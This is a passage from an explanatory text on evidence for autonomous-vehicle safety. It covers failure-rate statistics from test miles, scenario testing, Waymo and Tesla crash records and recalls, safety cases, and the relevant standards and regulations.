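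NVIDIA describes the classical stack as "safety-certified", and its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that Alpamayo works with independent safety checks. Certification usually means that an outside body has assessed the software, or how a company develops it, against a standard. This is useful evidence but not proof that the car avoids collisions. NVIDIA's descriptions do not include the arbitration layer's rule for choosing, a theorem about that rule or a measured rate of wrong choices.

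The rule matters because an arbitration layer that only compares scores can select an unsafe path, either when both paths are unsafe or when the unsafe one scores higher. A Simplex proof needs a check that rejects every unsafe action and a fallback that always has a safe one. If the layer checks each path against a proved condition, and the classical stack always has a manoeuvre that passes, the design could have a guarantee like that of Bansal and colleagues. The guarantee would still depend on whether both stacks can miss the same pedestrian.

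## Road statistics and safety cases

Proofs about networks and filters depend on assumptions about tyres, weather, cameras and other people. Engineers can check those assumptions only by testing and operating the vehicle, and measuring how often rare failures occur takes a great deal of driving.

### The rule of three

The calculation that bounded perception errors per frame also works for miles. If a vehicle has the same probability p of failing in every mile, and one mile doesn't affect the next, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

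(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most

3/n

The United States has about 1.1 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each death is treated as a separate crash, a vehicle must drive 3/(1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million, miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation reached almost the same figure, 275 million miles, in 2016.

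If one fatal crash occurs, the bound becomes 4.74/n and the required distance rises to about 430 million miles. Showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers takes far more miles. Over five billion miles, human drivers would have about 55 fatal crashes, and a vehicle 20% safer would have about 44. The difference of 11 is barely large enough to rule out chance with 95% confidence.

Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines partial prior knowledge with test results and takes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with both. Suppose a proof and checks on its assumptions make engineers 90% sure that a braking function never fails. The most pessimistic assumption for the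 other 10% is a failure rate just above the limit of 1.1 failures per 100 million miles, because testing would soon reveal a much higher rate. The engineers then need about 68 million failure-free miles, instead of 273 million, to be 95% sure that the function meets the limit. This saving depends on the initial 90% confidence, which a proof with doubtful assumptions doesn't justify.

### Software updates and new cities

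The rule assumes a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing environments can make that assumption false. After an update, the old miles are evidence about the new software only if the update made nothing worse. If a company drives 10 million miles between releases without a fatal crash, the miles from one release alone give an upper bound of 30 per 100 million miles, 27 times the human death rate. Companies therefore pool the miles from many releases, and the pooled rate can hide a fault introduced by the latest one.

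A new city can change the rate even if the software stays the same. The overall rate is an average over types of situation:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θᵢ is the failure rate in one type of situation and wᵢ is that type's share of the driving. Suppose a car fails once per million miles on ordinary roads and 50 times per million miles in roadworks. If roadworks make up 1% of its driving, its overall rate is about 1.5 failures per million miles. In a city where they make up 5%, the rate is about 3.5.

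### Testing by miles or by scenarios

Dangerous situations are rare in random driving, so most companies prefer scenario-based testing. Engineers divide the operational design domain into types of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and test variations of each type in simulation or on a track.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches with a model from software testing. In the simplest version, the vehicle has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of the situations it meets on the road. If testing reveals the fault, engineers remove it. After t randomly chosen situations, the expected failure rate is

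q(1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario-based testing, the factor (1 − q)ᵗ becomes the probability that none of the chosen tests reveals the fault.

Neither scenario-based testing nor random testing is always better at finding faults. Suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests, and a fault occurs in only one of 100 types of situation, where it causes a failure in 2% of cases. Scenario-based testing that divides the tests equally among the types includes 100 tests of that type and has an 87% chance of revealing the fault. Random testing samples situations as often as they occur in real driving, so its chance depends on how common the type is. If the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, random testing includes about ten examples of it and has an 18% chance of revealing the fault. If the type makes up 20%, random testing includes about 2,000 examples and is practically certain to reveal the fault.

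Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal use. A scenario search could find dozens of such faults and miss one that causes failures often.

A scenario test also gives no overall failure rate by itself. A car that passes 99% of difficult scenarios could be very safe or dangerous, depending on how often those scenarios occur. Engineers need the shares wᵢ to calculate θ, but the shares are hard to measure, and they change as cities build and repair roads.

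Simulated scenarios add the simulator's own error. In a worked example with invented numbers, Zhao and colleagues start with 17 near misses in 500 real tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails their check, which requires 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other. An improved simulator passes, and 50,000 more simulations put the near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Allowing two points for the simulator's error widens the range for the real road to between 0.7% and 5.0%. The 500 real tests had already given a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulations added almost nothing in this example. A tighter tolerance would make them more useful, but engineers would need more real tests to justify it.

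### Trials of robot policies

The rule of three also applies to robots, with n as the number of independent trials. When Huang and colleagues put a safety filter on a robot arm, it prevented collisions in all 240 runs. This gives 95% confidence that the collision rate in those conditions is at most about 1.2%. A warehouse robot doing 1,000 similar tasks a day could still have 12 collisions a day. In Agarwal's physical tests, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 42%.

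Choosing the best of several policies weakens the bound. A policy that fails 5.8% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in 50 trials in a row. If engineers test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 64%. They need to test the chosen policy on new trials before applying the rule to it.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has by far the largest public record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about 3 compared with 58 at the human rate.

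The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100. A crash involving Waymo usually includes only one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile.

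Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for serious injuries this way. The analysis also doesn't account for the time of day, and it pools many software releases. The reduction in injury crashes varies by type, from 96% for crashes between vehicles at junctions to 48% for rear-end crashes.

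An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the main finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. They could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

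This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drive, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's total is close to the 273 million miles given by the rule of three, but that number applies only to a record with no fatal crashes. Waymo also says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The data cover only surface streets, because Waymo has driven relatively few freeway miles.

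### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most serious problems in 2026 occurred on freeways. In April, six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company updated the software and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

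Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the problem returned, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins also reports that three more cars entered a closure a few days after another software update. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes three cars entering a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and the two reports may describe the same event under different dates. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

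On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

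Waymo says that the Burlingame incident involved no collisions or injuries. All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Crash statistics also omit violations that cause no harm, but a car driving at speed among road workers may be dangerous even if it hits no one.

### School buses and red lights

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. This is easy to write in temporal logic:

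□(stopped for bus ∧ lights flashing → (stay stopped U lights off))

Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly in autumn 2025. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. The police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

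Miles driven before August would not have revealed this fault, because it first appeared with the new release. The cars had already stopped or begun to stop for the bus, so a filter enforcing the formula could have kept them from moving on. The filter would have needed exceptions, though, such as allowing a car to make way for an ambulance.

Waymo finished updating the fleet on 17 November and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Austin's school district reported five more violations that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another on 1 December, after every car had the update.

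In May 2026, Waymo reported a similar failure to act on a detected danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not always stop.

Unlike driverless systems, Tesla's Full Self-Driving needs a human driver to supervise it at all times. In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), cars drove through red lights, sometimes after first stopping for them, and moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. In a separate investigation of driving in poor visibility, NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's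 *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns an allegation about Tesla's robotaxis, made in a petition and not yet confirmed.

These counts don't allow a fair comparison between the companies because Tesla's supervised system runs on a far larger fleet, its drivers prevent some failures, and the investigations rely largely on complaints.

None of these records shows that a trained network caused a violation. In its school-bus filing, Waymo blames a change in prediction, a task for which companies commonly use learning, but does not say whether the changed part was learned. For the construction zones, it cites a possible perception failure and a wrong priority, either of which could come from a network or from hand-written code. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Waymo combines end-to-end learning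 with coded rules and maps, while Tesla has moved to an end-to-end model. A network therefore probably chose many of the Tesla manoeuvres, but the investigation had not established why. The causes are clearer on the test track, where Fremont and colleagues could see from the software's internal records that Apollo's detector had missed the pedestrian.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo says it uses one to decide whether its system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) explain in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that results from formal methods, reliability analysis and monitoring during operation can all serve as evidence in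 a safety case.

For the braking car, the main claim might be that on wet or dry roads, at up to 20 m/s, it hits a stationary obstacle in at most one encounter in 100,000. Engineers can divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, a car that obeys the braking rule with b = 4 m/s² never hits the obstacle | Machine-checked proof | A bug in the proof checker |
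| Every command that reaches the brakes obeys the rule | Proof about the safety filter, tests for ways round it | A new software path to the brakes |
| The real car slows at 4 m/s² or harder | Braking tests on wet roads with worn tyres | Oil, ice, poor maintenance |
| The distance estimate is more than 10% too high in at most one encounter in 100,000 | 300,000 independent encounters without a larger error | Low sun, an unfamiliar kind of obstacle |
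| The car stops driving when conditions leave this range | Tests of the grip monitor and the fallback controller | A warning that comes too late |

The proof connects the other claims to the main one. If those other claims are all true, and the filter allows for a 10% error in distance, a collision is possible only in the rare encounters where the error is larger.

Doubts about the separate claims add up. If engineers are 95% confident in the claim about distance and 99% confident in each of the claims about the filter, brakes and monitor, their confidence that all four are true may be as low as 92%. Improving the proof would hardly raise that figure, so they should spend their time on the camera. The figure of 300,000 encounters comes from the rule of three, and that many would be very hard to collect on real roads.

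Monitoring keeps the safety case up to date. Every hard stop in the fleet provides a new measurement of the brakes, and one stop at 3.5 m/s² on a wet road would refute the third claim even if nobody was hurt. Fixes can still be slow. Waymo detected the first known school-bus violation through field monitoring on 22 September 2025 but did not start installing the fix until 5 November.

### What the standards require

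UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must cover, along with common mistakes. For learned components, the topics include the quality of the training data, how well the data cover the operational design domain, and the effects of retraining. The standard also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show during operation whether the safety case's claims are still true. It does not set a required number of test miles.

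ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. Developers who follow it look for unknown dangerous scenarios, reduce the risk from known ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control over how engineers collect and label data, testing, a safety argument, and monitoring after release.

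The United Nations has a rule that closely resembles the braking proof. The original version of its Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, required a car to avoid a slower vehicle cutting in ahead if, among other conditions, the time to collision was more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance, which is the stopping distance at 6 m/s² plus 0.35 seconds of travel. At 20 m/s it is 40.3 m. Manufacturers show that they comply through documents, audits and tests, and don't have to supply a proof. A broader regulation for automated driving, which United Nations negotiators completed in draft in January 2026, adds a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reporting from vehicles in use.

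The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works with people. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the network will perform well on new inputs and remain stable when inputs change slightly. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence.

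None of these documents requires a formal proof about a learned component, so a vehicle can comply with all of them without any proved guarantee. The omission is understandable, since verifiers can't yet handle the largest driving networks and a proof about a narrow property could give false reassurance.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, one of the computer scientists who signed the letter against Fetzer, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away any evidence against it. She wanted engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

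The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades without a disaster. This assumption made them less careful when looking for hazards.

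Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since developed a method that requires authors to record possible objections to each claim and answer them. The last column of the braking table is a partial example. Independent assessors can also help, although an assessor whom the developer chooses and pays may not be hostile.

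Defenders also point out that the alternatives have the same weakness. An engineer who wants a proof to succeed can choose a convenient value of b, and a fixed checklist written for older vehicles may leave out the hazards of new ones. These are good reasons to improve safety cases rather than abandon them, but there is little experimental evidence on how well the improvements work.

Waymo resumed freeway driving in June 2026 because it judged that its software update was good enough, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. The public record does not show whether bias or incomplete testing led to that judgement. This time, before its cars return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the Department of Motor Vehicles that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.
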